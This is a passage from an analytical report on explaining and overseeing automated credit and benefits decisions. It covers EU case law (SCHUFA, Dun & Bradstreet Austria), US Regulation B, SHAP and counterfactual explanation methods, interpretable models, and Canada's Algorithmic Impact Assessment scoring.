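The ruling's reach is less clear. The Court set no numerical threshold for "draws strongly". A bank that refuses almost everyone below a certain score clearly draws strongly on it, but a bank that approves a third of those applicants after looking at their payslips may not. The agency's legal position depends on how lenders use its scores, which it may know little about. Providers face a similar problem under the AI Act's draft guidelines.

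The ruling is hard to apply to the Dutch childcare benefits model. The officials never saw the risk score, so they can't have drawn on it when they decided whether a claim was valid. A parent would have had to argue that the automatic selection for review was itself a decision with significant effects, perhaps because new applicants then waited months for money.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what an explanation must contain

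The second case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy enough in an automated assessment. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already told her.

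The agency had told CK little, though it did say that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019, a federal court found this insufficient. CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce the decision, but the city considered that the agency had done enough, although the agency had supplied nothing new. CK sued again. The Vienna administrative court noticed that the information the agency had given CK, including a score, showed very good credit standing, whereas the actual profiling had led to her being refused.

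An expert appointed by the Vienna court said CK would need, at a minimum, the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert said the agency should also produce a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check that the information was true. The court asked the CJEU whether "meaningful information" had to include all of this.

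The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result. The organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, concisely and in a form the person can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard.

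The judges reached this conclusion partly by comparing translations of the GDPR. The Dutch text uses a word meaning "useful" where the English has "meaningful", while the Spanish and Polish texts emphasise importance. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so information has to be both relevant and intelligible. The stronger argument was based on purpose, since people have the right to contest automated decisions and cannot do so properly without understanding the reasons for them.

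An agency therefore doesn't normally have to publish its algorithm to satisfy an applicant. The judgment suggests that it could be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. In a case like hers, this counterfactual explanation would be more useful than the formula. However, she would find it hard to know whether it was true, and this agency's record gave her good reason to question it.

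The Court's ruling on trade secrets addresses part of that problem. An organisation that believes an explanation would reveal a secret must submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). Austria had a rule that generally denied access wherever a business secret was at stake, but the judgment makes that rule unlawful, the German-language privacy blog datenschutz notizen reports. Secrecy can still limit what CK sees, but the agency can no longer decide this alone. How well the check works will depend on the authority's expertise, and the Vienna court had needed an outside expert to work out what to ask for.

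### What a refused applicant can do with each

A US lender might deny an applicant credit partly because her credit report shows four recent inquiries from lenders, two of which belong to someone with the same name. The lender sends her a letter that lists "number of recent inquiries" as a principal reason, names the credit agency that supplied the report, and explains that she can get a free copy and dispute errors. This is often enough for her to correct the mistake without a lawyer and without knowing that a model was involved.

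The list helps much less if the data are correct but the model uses them badly. Suppose the lender takes points off for an applicant's address. Giving "length of residence" as the reason would be false. "Address" would be accurate, but she would not learn from it how much her address mattered or what the lender inferred from it. She should learn more from the EU account of procedure and principles, and can then argue that the lender should not use addresses in this way. Under the contract and consent exceptions, she can also ask for a human review, which Regulation B does not entitle her to.

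The EU right also takes more effort to use. A US lender must send a notice about every refusal, while a European applicant has to ask for the explanation under Article 15 and may have to go to court to get it. Few people would pursue an explanation for a refused €10 phone contract for as long as CK did. CK won a final decision in October 2019 and was still trying to enforce it when the CJEU ruled in February 2025.

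US law also avoids the gap that concerned the CJEU, and does so more simply, by requiring the lender to give the reasons wherever its information came from. The sample letters in the CFPB's Appendix C even state that the credit agency "played no part in our decision", which would often be wrong in Europe under the SCHUFA ruling. A US lender that buys a score cannot just pass on the key factors the agency lists, because the commentary treats those as a separate disclosure that does not replace the lender's own reasons.

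### How a "solely automated" trigger rewards a nominal human

A lender whose model refuses applicants automatically could pay an employee to confirm each refusal. At twenty seconds per case, one person could confirm over 1,400 in an eight-hour day. If these confirmations took the refusals outside Article 22, the lender would escape the ban and the duty to offer human intervention, and it could dispute its duty to explain the logic. The applicant would get the same refusal but have fewer rights than if no employee had confirmed it. Careful review would give the lender no further legal advantage.

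European data protection authorities anticipated this loophole in their joint guidelines of 2018, which state that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. SCHUFA closes another part of the loophole, since a bank employee can't change the fact that the agency produced the score automatically. It is less certain whether the ruling helps against a bank that calculates its own scores. The Court's reading of "decision" is broad enough to cover an in-house score. But the Court was worried about a gap in protection that arose because three parties were involved, and a bank that runs its own model has the information the applicant wants.

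Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The minister can make regulations specifying what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement. Earlier guidance on AI from the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, says that reviewers should weigh up and interpret the system's recommendation, consider other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation.

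The employee with twenty seconds per case would fail this test. A loan officer who spends four minutes on each file and agrees with the model 98 per cent of the time is much harder to classify. She may be deferring to the score, or the model may be right about nearly all of these applicants. A regulator can't tell which from her rate of agreement, and would have to look at what she read and what happened when she disagreed.

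The same Act also reduced what a lender can gain by adding a nominal human reviewer. It lifted the general ban on automated decisions and kept strict limits mainly for those that use sensitive data, such as health records. For an ordinary loan, a UK lender can automate the decision if it informs applicants, lets them respond and contest the outcome, and provides human intervention on request. Having someone approve decisions without reviewing them could now save the lender only the cost of these safeguards.

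The EU may move in a similar direction. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22, in a bill separate from the Digital Omnibus that delayed the AI Act. The proposal would reword the ban as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. It would also make clear that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. This would give lenders more legal certainty and remove one reason to add a nominal human reviewer, but Article 22 would still cover only decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

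Regulation B and the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act are not limited to decisions a machine made alone, so a lender gains nothing under either by having someone sign off the model's refusals. Lenders must explain far more decisions as a result, but US lenders have done so for decades, which suggests that the cost is bearable. Human review of every refusal would be much more expensive. It makes more sense to limit the right to human review to decisions a machine made alone, since an applicant whose file a loan officer has already read carefully has less need for a second review.

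## What explanation methods can show about a decision

Regulation B and the GDPR depend on someone being able to work out why a model scored an applicant badly. For a complex model, this means using a post-hoc explanation. Researchers have developed several explanation methods for credit models, which use tabular data with one row per person and one column per fact. These methods explain different things about a decision, so two of them can give an applicant different guidance even if both are correct.

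### Dividing up one applicant's risk

Suppose a lender's model considers only whether an applicant has a low income and whether she has a short credit history. The lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 30 per cent.

| Applicant | Estimated risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate income, long history | 10% | Loan |
| Low income, long history | 15% | Loan |
| Adequate income, short history | 25% | Loan |
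| Low income, short history | 60% | Refusal |

The refused applicant's risk is 50 points higher than that of the reference applicant in the first row. A feature attribution divides these 50 points between income and history. This is difficult because neither has a fixed effect. A low income adds 5 points for someone with a long history and 35 for someone with a short one.

Shapley attribution, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, solves this by averaging. It starts from the reference applicant and changes one fact at a time until she matches the refused applicant. There are two possible orders:

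- If income changes first, the risk rises from 10 to 15 and then, with history, from 15 to 60. Income adds 5 points and history adds 45.
- If history changes first, the risk rises from 10 to 25 and then, with income, from 25 to 60. History adds 15 points and income adds 35.

Income's average is (5 + 35) / 2 = 20 points, and history's is (45 + 15) / 2 = 30 points. The two averages add up to the full 50 points.

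The general formula for a feature j in a model with n features is

φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here S is a set of other features that have already changed, |S| is the number of features in it, and v(S) is the model's output after those changes. The sum covers every such set, including the empty one. The factorial fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. With two features, both weights are ½, so φ(income) = ½ × (15 − 10) + ½ × (60 − 25) = 20.

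Income alone accounts for 5 of the 50 points, and history alone for 15. The other 30 appear only when the two occur together, and the Shapley method assigns half of them to each. This equal split is a reasonable convention, but nothing in the model requires it.

SHAP is the best-known software for computing such attributions. An exact calculation covers every combination of features, so the number of model runs doubles with each added feature. Six features need 64 runs for each reference applicant, and forty would need about a trillion, so software has to use shortcuts or approximate.

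### What the applicant would have to change

Counterfactual explanations for the same refusal are easy to read from the table. The applicant's risk would be 25 per cent with an adequate income and 15 per cent with a long history, and either change alone would get her the loan.

The attributions and the counterfactuals are both correct, but they lead to different advice. If the lender gives the applicant the larger attribution as its main reason, she learns that her credit history is too short, and she may wait years for it to lengthen. The counterfactuals show that a better-paid job would be enough. A higher income would lower her risk by 35 points, but she might subtract only the 20 points attributed to income from 60, get 40, and wrongly conclude that earning more would not be enough.

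She can't tell from the attributions alone which kind of model the lender uses. A second lender's model might give 30 per cent for low income only and 40 per cent for short history only, with the other two figures unchanged. The Shapley attributions would again be 20 and 30, but a higher income would leave her at 40 per cent and still refused.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves a general result of this kind. It calls an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model could be. SHAP explanations fail this test if the recipient knows only that the model is a decision tree, and counterfactuals fail it for another very broad class of models. The researchers also derive conditions under which explanations are informative. In the loan example, it would be enough to know that the second lender's model simply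 adds up separate effects, since the figures 20 and 30 would then describe it completely.

The gap between attribution and useful advice also appears in real data. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) describes a test on home-equity credit records in which 41 per cent of refused applicants could have got credit by changing a single feature. Only 22.7 per cent of the SHAP explanations included such a feature. A version of SHAP that accounted for what people can actually change raised the figure to 29.7 per cent. The researchers then built explanations directly from the features that could reverse a refusal. This solves the problem for people who have such a feature, but most of the refused applicants in that test needed to change more than one feature.

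Counterfactuals have a different weakness. There are often too many of them. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) reports more than 100 for each person in a German credit dataset with 20 features. A letter with 100 suggestions would not be useful, so someone has to decide which changes are realistic. A method that looks for the smallest change also needs a way to compare different kinds of change, such as €2,000 more income and one more year at the same address.

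### Compared with whom

All the attributions so far depend on the reference applicant. If the lender compares the refused applicant with someone who has a low income and a long history, the difference in risk is 45 points. Both have low incomes, so income gets 0 and history gets 45. If the lender instead compares the refused applicant with someone who has an adequate income and a short history, the difference is 35 points, and income gets all of it.

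Choosing a reference who got the loan seems sensible, since the applicant wants to know how she differs from the people the lender accepted. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) takes this approach. The approach narrows the choice but doesn't settle it, because all three possible references in the loan example were accepted.

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, use a simulation to show how the choice of comparison group can change the main reason for a refusal. One refused applicant had recently fallen seriously behind on payments and was using 53 per cent of the credit available to her on credit cards and other revolving accounts. When she was compared with a broad sample of people who had only just passed, her missed payments contributed most to the refusal. When she was compared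 with people who had also just passed but had payment histories closer to hers, her use of credit became the largest factor, because they used only 27 per cent of their available credit on average. Regulation B's official commentary accepts more than one comparison group, so either reason could be correct.

The simulation also shows that an attribution may not be specific enough for a refusal letter. Sudjianto and Burakov treat a person's credit limit, balance and percentage of credit used as one block, because changing one without the others would create an impossible record. But if this block contributes most to a refusal, the lender still has to work out whether the letter should say that the balance was too high or the limit too low.

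### Methods that disagree about the same decision

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan refusal for which one method indicated that a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal and another indicated that it counted against it.

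The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets and found frequent disagreement about which features mattered most. A later survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), reports that the median correlation between the methods' rankings was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order. Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the answers, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

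Bordt and colleagues ran four explanation methods on one model's result for one person. SHAP attributed a large share of the result to the first of twelve features, while a counterfactual method ranked the ninth feature highest.

Explanation methods still disagree. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compares SHAP and LIME on a credit-risk model. LIME fits a simple linear model to the complex model's behaviour around a given case. Over the whole dataset, the two methods shared eight of their top ten features, but the feature LIME ranked first, whether the person owned their home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. These rankings average over many people. If the same disagreement arose over a single refusal, a lender that followed the commentary's advice to give no more than four reasons would mention home ownership if it used LIME but not if it used SHAP.

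*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that many reported disagreements between explanation methods reveal little because the methods measured different things. A fair comparison requires both methods to explain the same output, use the same reference and treat missing features the same way. If the order of the features still changes between runs, the method itself is unreliable.

The objection is correct, as the loan example shows: the correct attributions are 20 and 30 points with one reference, and 0 and 45 with another. But the applicant receives only one set of reasons, so a law that requires "the reasons" without specifying a comparison lets the lender choose it. Better methods won't remove the choice either. The survey cites a proof that no attribution method can satisfy all of a short list of intuitive requirements, which include attributions that add up to the full difference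 and a form of faithfulness to the model.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) tried to reduce disagreement between explanation methods by changing how the models they explain are trained. This could spare data scientists some confusion, but two methods can agree and both describe the model badly.

### Fidelity and stability

A rule could require explanations to have properties that an inspector can measure, without prescribing one method. Two such properties are particularly useful.

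Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. An inspector can measure it by using the explanation to predict the model's output for altered applications, then comparing her predictions with the actual outputs. If she reads the 20 points attributed to income as the effect of making the applicant's income adequate, she will predict that the risk falls from 60 to 40 per cent. The model gives 25 per cent, so her prediction is off by 15 points. The counterfactual "with an adequate income you would have got the loan" passes this test, but it covers only that one change.

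*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turns explanations into a predictor and compares its accuracy with the original model's. The gap was small on the datasets tested, which is encouraging for post-hoc methods. The researchers also describe a mistake they caught during development. Reading the most obvious field in LIME's output reversed the direction of every explanation, and fidelity became negative, meaning the explanations predicted worse than a constant guess. A lender that made this mistake without measuring fidelity could give rejected applicants the facts that had counted in their favour as the reasons for refusal.

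Stability is how little an explanation changes when nothing relevant has changed. An inspector could test it by running the method twice on one application, changing the applicant's income by a few euros, or retraining the model on a slightly different sample of past customers. Krishna and colleagues' measure of agreement between methods can also be used to measure stability. It is the number of top reasons that two explanations share, divided by the number of top reasons in each. If three out of four reasons stay the same, the result is 0.75.

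The stability of explanations varies between methods and between portfolios. SHAP was more stable than LIME on the artificial data used in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026). *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) cites Chen and colleagues, who found that explanations of credit scores became less stable as the numbers of repayments and defaults became more unequal. Most borrowers repay, so a lender's data usually has this imbalance.

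Explanations are hardest to keep stable when the model changes. Bordt and colleagues trained two different models on the same diabetes data. The models agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, but their SHAP explanations differed even for a case where both made the same prediction. On the German credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another. An applicant who spends a year following a lender's advice could easily find that the recommended changes no longer lead to approval because the lender has a new model.

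A rule should probably require explanations to be both faithful to the model and stable, since a lender could make its explanations perfectly stable by sending everyone the same letter. Meeting both requirements shows only that an explanation describes the model well, and the model may be wrong about the person. In an example from Bordt and colleagues, a medical model has data on age but none on smoking, so a faithful explanation of its diagnosis could give age as the reason for a disease that smoking caused.

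### When the lender and the applicant want different things

Bordt and colleagues think post-hoc explanations fail for a more basic reason in the situations that most concern legislators. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as a company helping doctors use its skin cancer tool, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to someone who may contest it. Everyone in a cooperative setting benefits from the most accurate explanation, but the bank benefits from one that is hard to challenge.

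One argument is that an explanation helps an applicant contest a decision or do better next time only if it is true. But a complex model generally has no single true reason for its output, so several explanations may be equally defensible. A supplier can choose or shape an explanation to suit its own interests, and the applicant often can't tell.

They don't think an outside examiner would solve this. To check whether an explanation reflects the model at all, she needs to submit invented applications and see the results. Once she can do that, she can test the model directly, for example by comparing its refusal rates for men and women, and no longer needs the bank's explanations. With the source code and training data, she could also confirm that the bank had run its explanation method properly, but not that the explanation was the correct one.

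This argument is convincing for regulators, who mostly look for patterns across many cases, but less so for individual applicants, who can't test the model. An applicant refused because of another person's loan inquiries still needs a letter that mentions those inquiries. The lender may be willing to tell her, since it loses a good customer if the data are wrong. The lender's and applicant's interests conflict most when the real reason is unlawful or embarrassing, and direct testing is then much safer than relying on what the lender says.

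The EU was still negotiating the AI Act when the paper appeared, and the researchers asked legislators to clarify whether high-risk systems would have to be explainable. Article 13 still doesn't settle this. If the law required explanations in a strong sense, they wrote, suppliers would have to replace black boxes with inherently interpretable models. They expected such models to be harder to misrepresent, but knew of no research that had tested this in settings where interests conflict.

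### Models simple enough to read

According to *Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization* (2026), the simplest inherently interpretable models are points tables, which have only a few variables and small whole-number weights. Expert panels used to draw up many of these tables by hand, without data, whereas newer software searches for the table that predicts best.

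The invented loan model fits exactly into such a table. An applicant gets 1 point for a low income and 2 for a short history. Totals of 0, 1, 2 and 3 correspond to risks of 10, 15, 25 and 60 per cent, and the lender refuses anyone with 3 points. An applicant with this table can work out every counterfactual herself, including that neither problem alone would have led to a refusal.

A rule list is a short series of if-then statements. In the loan example, one rule reproduces every decision: if income is low and history is short, refuse; otherwise, approve. However, the applicant no longer sees the risks behind the decisions.

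An additive model can handle more detail. It gives each feature its own curve, such as one showing how risk falls as income rises, and adds up the values. These curves alone cannot reproduce the loan model, because the separate effects give a risk of only 10 + 5 + 15 = 30 per cent for someone with both problems. Some additive models therefore include terms for pairs of features. The best-known is the explainable boosting machine (EBM).

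According to Koike (2026), in *BAM*, the curves and surfaces that EBMs and similar methods learn are often too irregular for practitioners to interpret or compare with what experts know. Koike restricted the learned effect of every pair of features to a simple shape. Across six benchmarks, the resulting models were about as accurate as standard additive models without feature pairs, and nearly as accurate as those with them. Using fewer features can also make a model readable. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) used a black-box model to identify the most important features and then trained interpretable models on those alone. This removed more than 80 per cent of the features without reducing accuracy.

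### Whether simple models cost accuracy

Researchers usually compare models by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who defaulted than to a randomly chosen person who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, a black-box model reached an AUC of 0.917 and an additive model reached 0.900. Out of 100 pairs of one positive and one negative case, the black box would rank about 92 correctly and the additive model 90. The researchers conclude that the additive model's lower AUC is a real drawback, and that an accurate black box with good post-hoc explanations is a reasonable alternative.

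The gap is larger for the simplest models. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) tested a new type of opaque model trained in advance on huge numbers of mostly artificial tables. In an experiment on six credit datasets with a 15 per cent default rate, one such model, TabPFN-3, had an average AUC of 0.783. CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, reached 0.770. Logistic regression, the usual basis for a traditional scorecard, reached 0.716.

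When defaults became very rare, at a rate of 0.25 per cent, logistic regression narrowly overtook CatBoost, scoring 0.689 to 0.683, though TabPFN-3 still led with 0.718. Logistic regression also estimated the overall level of risk better. Across 14 datasets, the average default rate it predicted was almost exactly right, while TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults in every dataset, by 1.4 percentage points on average. A lender can correct this underestimate afterwards, and it matters less for approving loans than for deciding how much capital to hold.

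Logistic regression is not the strongest interpretable model, so these figures probably overstate what a lender would lose by avoiding black boxes. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi et al., 2026) compared only interpretable methods. On 79 datasets where the task was to sort cases into two classes, as in lending, explainable boosting machines were slightly ahead and most of the others performed about equally well. A lender that has decided to use an interpretable model may therefore be able to choose a very simple one with little further loss of performance.

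General benchmarks are less favourable to interpretable models. *TabArena* (2025) rates models on many kinds of tabular data using Elo, a system from chess in which a lead of 240 points means winning about four times out of five. LightGBM, another method based on many trees, scored 1532, EBMs 1292 and linear models 919. An Elo rating depends heavily on how often a model wins, so the differences in accuracy could be small. Opaque models have since improved. On the newer leaderboard in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, one of the pretrained models scores 1747 and CatBoost 1394. EBMs were already well behind CatBoost in 2025, so the gap between them and the best models has probably grown.

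Researchers have long disagreed about whether interpretable models must be less accurate. According to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 methods on credit data in 2015 and found that those combining many models gained 0.03 to 0.05 in AUC. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, and argued that researchers who believed the myth had stopped trying to build interpretable models. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) added that simple, accurate models exist for many real datasets.

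The newer results are consistent with the 2018 claim, which is only that a conflict isn't inevitable. But they make it risky to assume that a simple model will be just as good. In lending, the loss in performance seems to be small for a good additive model and larger for a basic scorecard, and it varies with the amount of data and how rare defaults are. A ban on opaque models wherever a simple one does as well would therefore require each lender to make a serious attempt to build a simple model and compare the two on its own data.

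## Duties for "high-impact" AI in Canada, South Korea and US federal agencies

Whether an interpretable model is worth some loss of accuracy depends partly on how badly a wrong decision could hurt someone. Canada, South Korea and the United States all tie duties to this potential harm. Canadian federal departments calculate it with a questionnaire. South Korea has a statutory list of fields, somewhat like the EU's high-risk list, and also considers how serious the impact could be. US agencies must consider how much a decision relies on the system's output. The Canadian and US rules cover only the government's own use of AI, while the Korean law is aimed mainly at companies.

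### How Canada scores a system

The Treasury Board is the cabinet committee that sets rules for Canada's federal administration. It launched its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in March 2019, and new systems have had to comply since April 2020, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The directive covers any system, tool or statistical model that a department uses to make an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says the directive applies even where an officer makes the final decision. It would probably cover a model like the Dutch one, which only chose files for officials to check.

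Before using such a system, the department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the result. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, in its May 2026 edition, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
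| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |

The mitigation answers can earn up to 77 points, for measures such as consulting outsiders, keeping an audit trail and giving clients a way to challenge decisions. If the department earns at least 80 per cent of them, it deducts 15 per cent from the raw score. The final score, as a percentage of 169, gives the level: up to 25 per cent is Level I, 26 to 50 is Level II, 51 to 75 is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

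Oddly, because the weights let data contribute slightly more than impact, a harmless system that combines sensitive records from several sources may score higher than a more dangerous one with simple inputs. A system with the maximum score for both impact and decision would have 60 points, or 36 per cent, which puts it only in Level II unless it scores at least 26 more points elsewhere. A system with such serious effects would usually score in other areas too, but no single answer is enough to put it in a higher level.

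The deduction can also change the level. A system with 90 raw points scores 53 per cent, which is Level III. With 62 mitigation points, its score falls to 76.5, or 45 per cent, which is Level II. Although there is a reasonable case for rewarding precautions, many of the mitigation questions concern documents and procedures, and an audit trail does not reduce the harm a wrong refusal does to the person refused.

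### What each level requires

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in the text that preceded an amendment of June 2025, set these duties:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | General description published for common results | Explanation to the client with every refusal or regulatory action | As Level II | As Level II |
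| Human involvement | None required | None required | Human intervention points during the process and a human final decision | As Level III |
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion |
| Approval | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

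A department can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts. According to the Government of Canada, the 2025 amendment aimed to increase transparency, make senior officials more accountable and improve testing and monitoring.

The duty to explain decisions increases from Level I to Level II, and the duty to involve a person increases from Level II to Level III. A department may let a system that scores 50 per cent refuse people by itself, provided that the department explains each refusal, but at 51 per cent a person must make the decision.

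The directive specifies less than Article 14 of the EU's AI Act about what this person must be able to do. It requires staff to have enough training to "review, explain and oversee" the system's operations, but it doesn't set out separate powers to disregard an output or halt the system. An officer at Level III could make every final decision by accepting the system's recommendation.

### One assessment, question by question

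When new information arrives about an employment insurance claim, officers may have to recalculate the benefit. Since 2013, this has created about 300,000 tasks a year, and more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* proposed reducing the backlog with a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. The model predicts whether recalculating an old claim would raise the benefit rate, lower it or leave it unchanged. The programme can then close the files with no predicted change, and officers can start with the claims that probably need a correction.

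The department's answers gave the model a raw score of 30:

| Part of the questionnaire | Answers that earned points | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for automation | Service would be slow or inefficient without the system | 2 |
| Decision | It concerns social assistance | 1 |
| Impact | Partial automation (2), reversible effects (1), brief effects (1), and five ratings of "little to no impact" (1 each) | 9 |
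| Data | Personal information (4), used to decide about the same people (2), several sources (4), links to other IT systems (4), and four answers on security, control and collection (1 each) | 18 |

The department used an older version of the questionnaire. An earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* allowed up to 126 risk points and 46 mitigation points. If those limits applied, 30 risk points would be just under 24 per cent, which fits the published result of Level I. The model's 29 mitigation points were too few to qualify for the deduction.

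More than half of the score comes from data. The questions about effects on claimants added little because the department chose the lowest rating for each one. Its main evidence for those ratings was that the model correctly identifies claims with no change 90 per cent of the time. In the worst case, the programme would close the file of someone who was owed more money.

Two of the department's answers on interpretability seem inconsistent. It said the algorithm would not be difficult to interpret or explain, so it got no risk points for that, but it also said the system could not produce reasons for its decisions when required. It may have meant that the general method is easy to describe, although nobody had built a way to extract reasons for a single claim. Being unable to give such reasons breaks no rule at Level I, where the directive requires only a general published description.

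Two other answers seem to contradict each other. The department reported that the system would interface with other IT systems, which added 4 points to its impact score. It then received a mitigation point for using the information in a closed system with no connection to any other. Correcting either answer would have left the model at Level I, but judging by the published form, nobody seems to have compared the two.

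The department added human checks that Level I doesn't require. Officers review random samples of claims that the model predicts will stay the same, and they recalculate a claim if the claimant asks about it. But Level I doesn't require notice, so a claimant may have no reason to ask. The random checks are therefore more dependable, provided that officers review enough claims to notice which kinds the model gets wrong.

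### A similar model, a different level

The same official had earlier assessed a very similar model, a one-off version for old claims. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for that model gave it a lower raw score, 27, but put it at Level II. The most likely reason is that the department used version 0.9.1 of the questionnaire, which presumably had a lower maximum score.

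The department also answered some questions differently. In the earlier assessment, it said that the project was in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation, which added 3 points. In the later one, it said that the project was not. Those 3 points would have raised the later model's score to 33, or 26 per cent of 126, and put it at Level II too. The department would then have needed an outside review, a public notice and an explanation for each refusal, although it would still have been debatable whether closing a file unchanged counts as refusing a benefit.

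The department also described the automation differently in the two documents, first as replacing a decision that a human would otherwise make and later as only supporting an officer. Both models sorted claims into the same three groups so that the programme could close claims with no expected change.

The earlier assessment estimates that a claimant whose increase the model missed would lose $300 at the median and $900 on average. It also estimates that a recalculation has about a 10 per cent chance of changing anything. If the model's 90 per cent is its overall accuracy, it would be no more accurate than a rule that closed every file. If the figure is how often its "no change" predictions are right, those predictions are no better than picking files at random. The model could still be valuable if it finds most of the claims that need correcting, but neither assessment reports what share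 it finds.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) has since added questions to the questionnaire about whether the training data represent the clients, whether variables could stand in for protected characteristics, and what happens to people whom the system wrongly includes or overlooks. These questions would have been useful for both insurance models. Some of them let a department answer "unsure", but the Secretariat still instructs departments to choose the lowest-scoring option for any question whose answer is unknown. A department that hasn't investigated a risk can therefore score lower than one that has investigated and found it.

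### Hiding the model from the officer

In November 2025, Canada's immigration department published an assessment of a model for students who want to extend their study permits. The model received 58 raw points and 69 mitigation points and was rated Level II, according to Immigration News Canada's *Canada's New Automation Tool To Fast-Track Study Permit Extensions* (2025). Using the current maximum scores, the mitigation deduction would lower its score from 34 to 29 per cent without changing the level.

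The model can find an applicant eligible but can't refuse anyone or recommend a refusal. It sends every file it doesn't approve to an officer. The department chose a decision tree, a series of simple questions that a person can follow, so that the result would be explainable. An officer also checks each applicant for security, criminal and health problems and makes the final decision, although Level II would not require that.

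Although this model is readable, the officers don't know its rules and receive no information about its analysis. The department withholds this information to prevent automation bias. That is a clearer justification than the Dutch authorities gave for hiding their risk score, and the design is safer for applicants because the only action the model can take is to approve. But an officer can overturn an eligibility finding if something in the later check contradicts it, and she could more easily notice a contradiction if she knew what the model had relied on.

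The department plans to compare the model's findings with human decisions and to check error rates for different groups. Analysts need to see the rules to do this. It is probably sensible to hide the rules from officers but show them to analysts, as long as the analysts can change the model when they find a problem.

### Canada's failed law for companies

The directive doesn't apply to private companies. The government tried to cover them with the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which it introduced in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, together with a new privacy law. The proposed act excluded federal government institutions.

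The bill would have required a company responsible for a "high-impact system" to assess and reduce the risk of harm and biased output, monitor its precautions and publish a plain-language description of the system. It left the criteria for "high-impact" to later regulations, so members of parliament debated these duties without knowing which companies would have them.

In March 2023, the industry department published a companion document with the factors it had in mind, including the severity of possible harm, the scale of use, whether people could realistically opt out, and imbalances of power between them and the company. The document also explained that human oversight meant developers would have to design a high-impact system so that the people running it could exercise meaningful oversight, including "a level of interpretability appropriate to the context". This wording links the two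 requirements unusually directly, because it makes interpretability part of what oversight requires. It gives no method for deciding what level is appropriate.

The minister responsible, François-Philippe Champagne, replaced the open definition with a list in October 2023. The government's proposed amendments named seven classes of use:

1. decisions about employment, such as hiring, pay and dismissal;
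2. decisions about whether to provide a service to someone, at what cost and with what priority;
3. the use of biometric information to identify people without their consent or to assess their behaviour or state of mind;
4. the moderation and ranking of content on online platforms;
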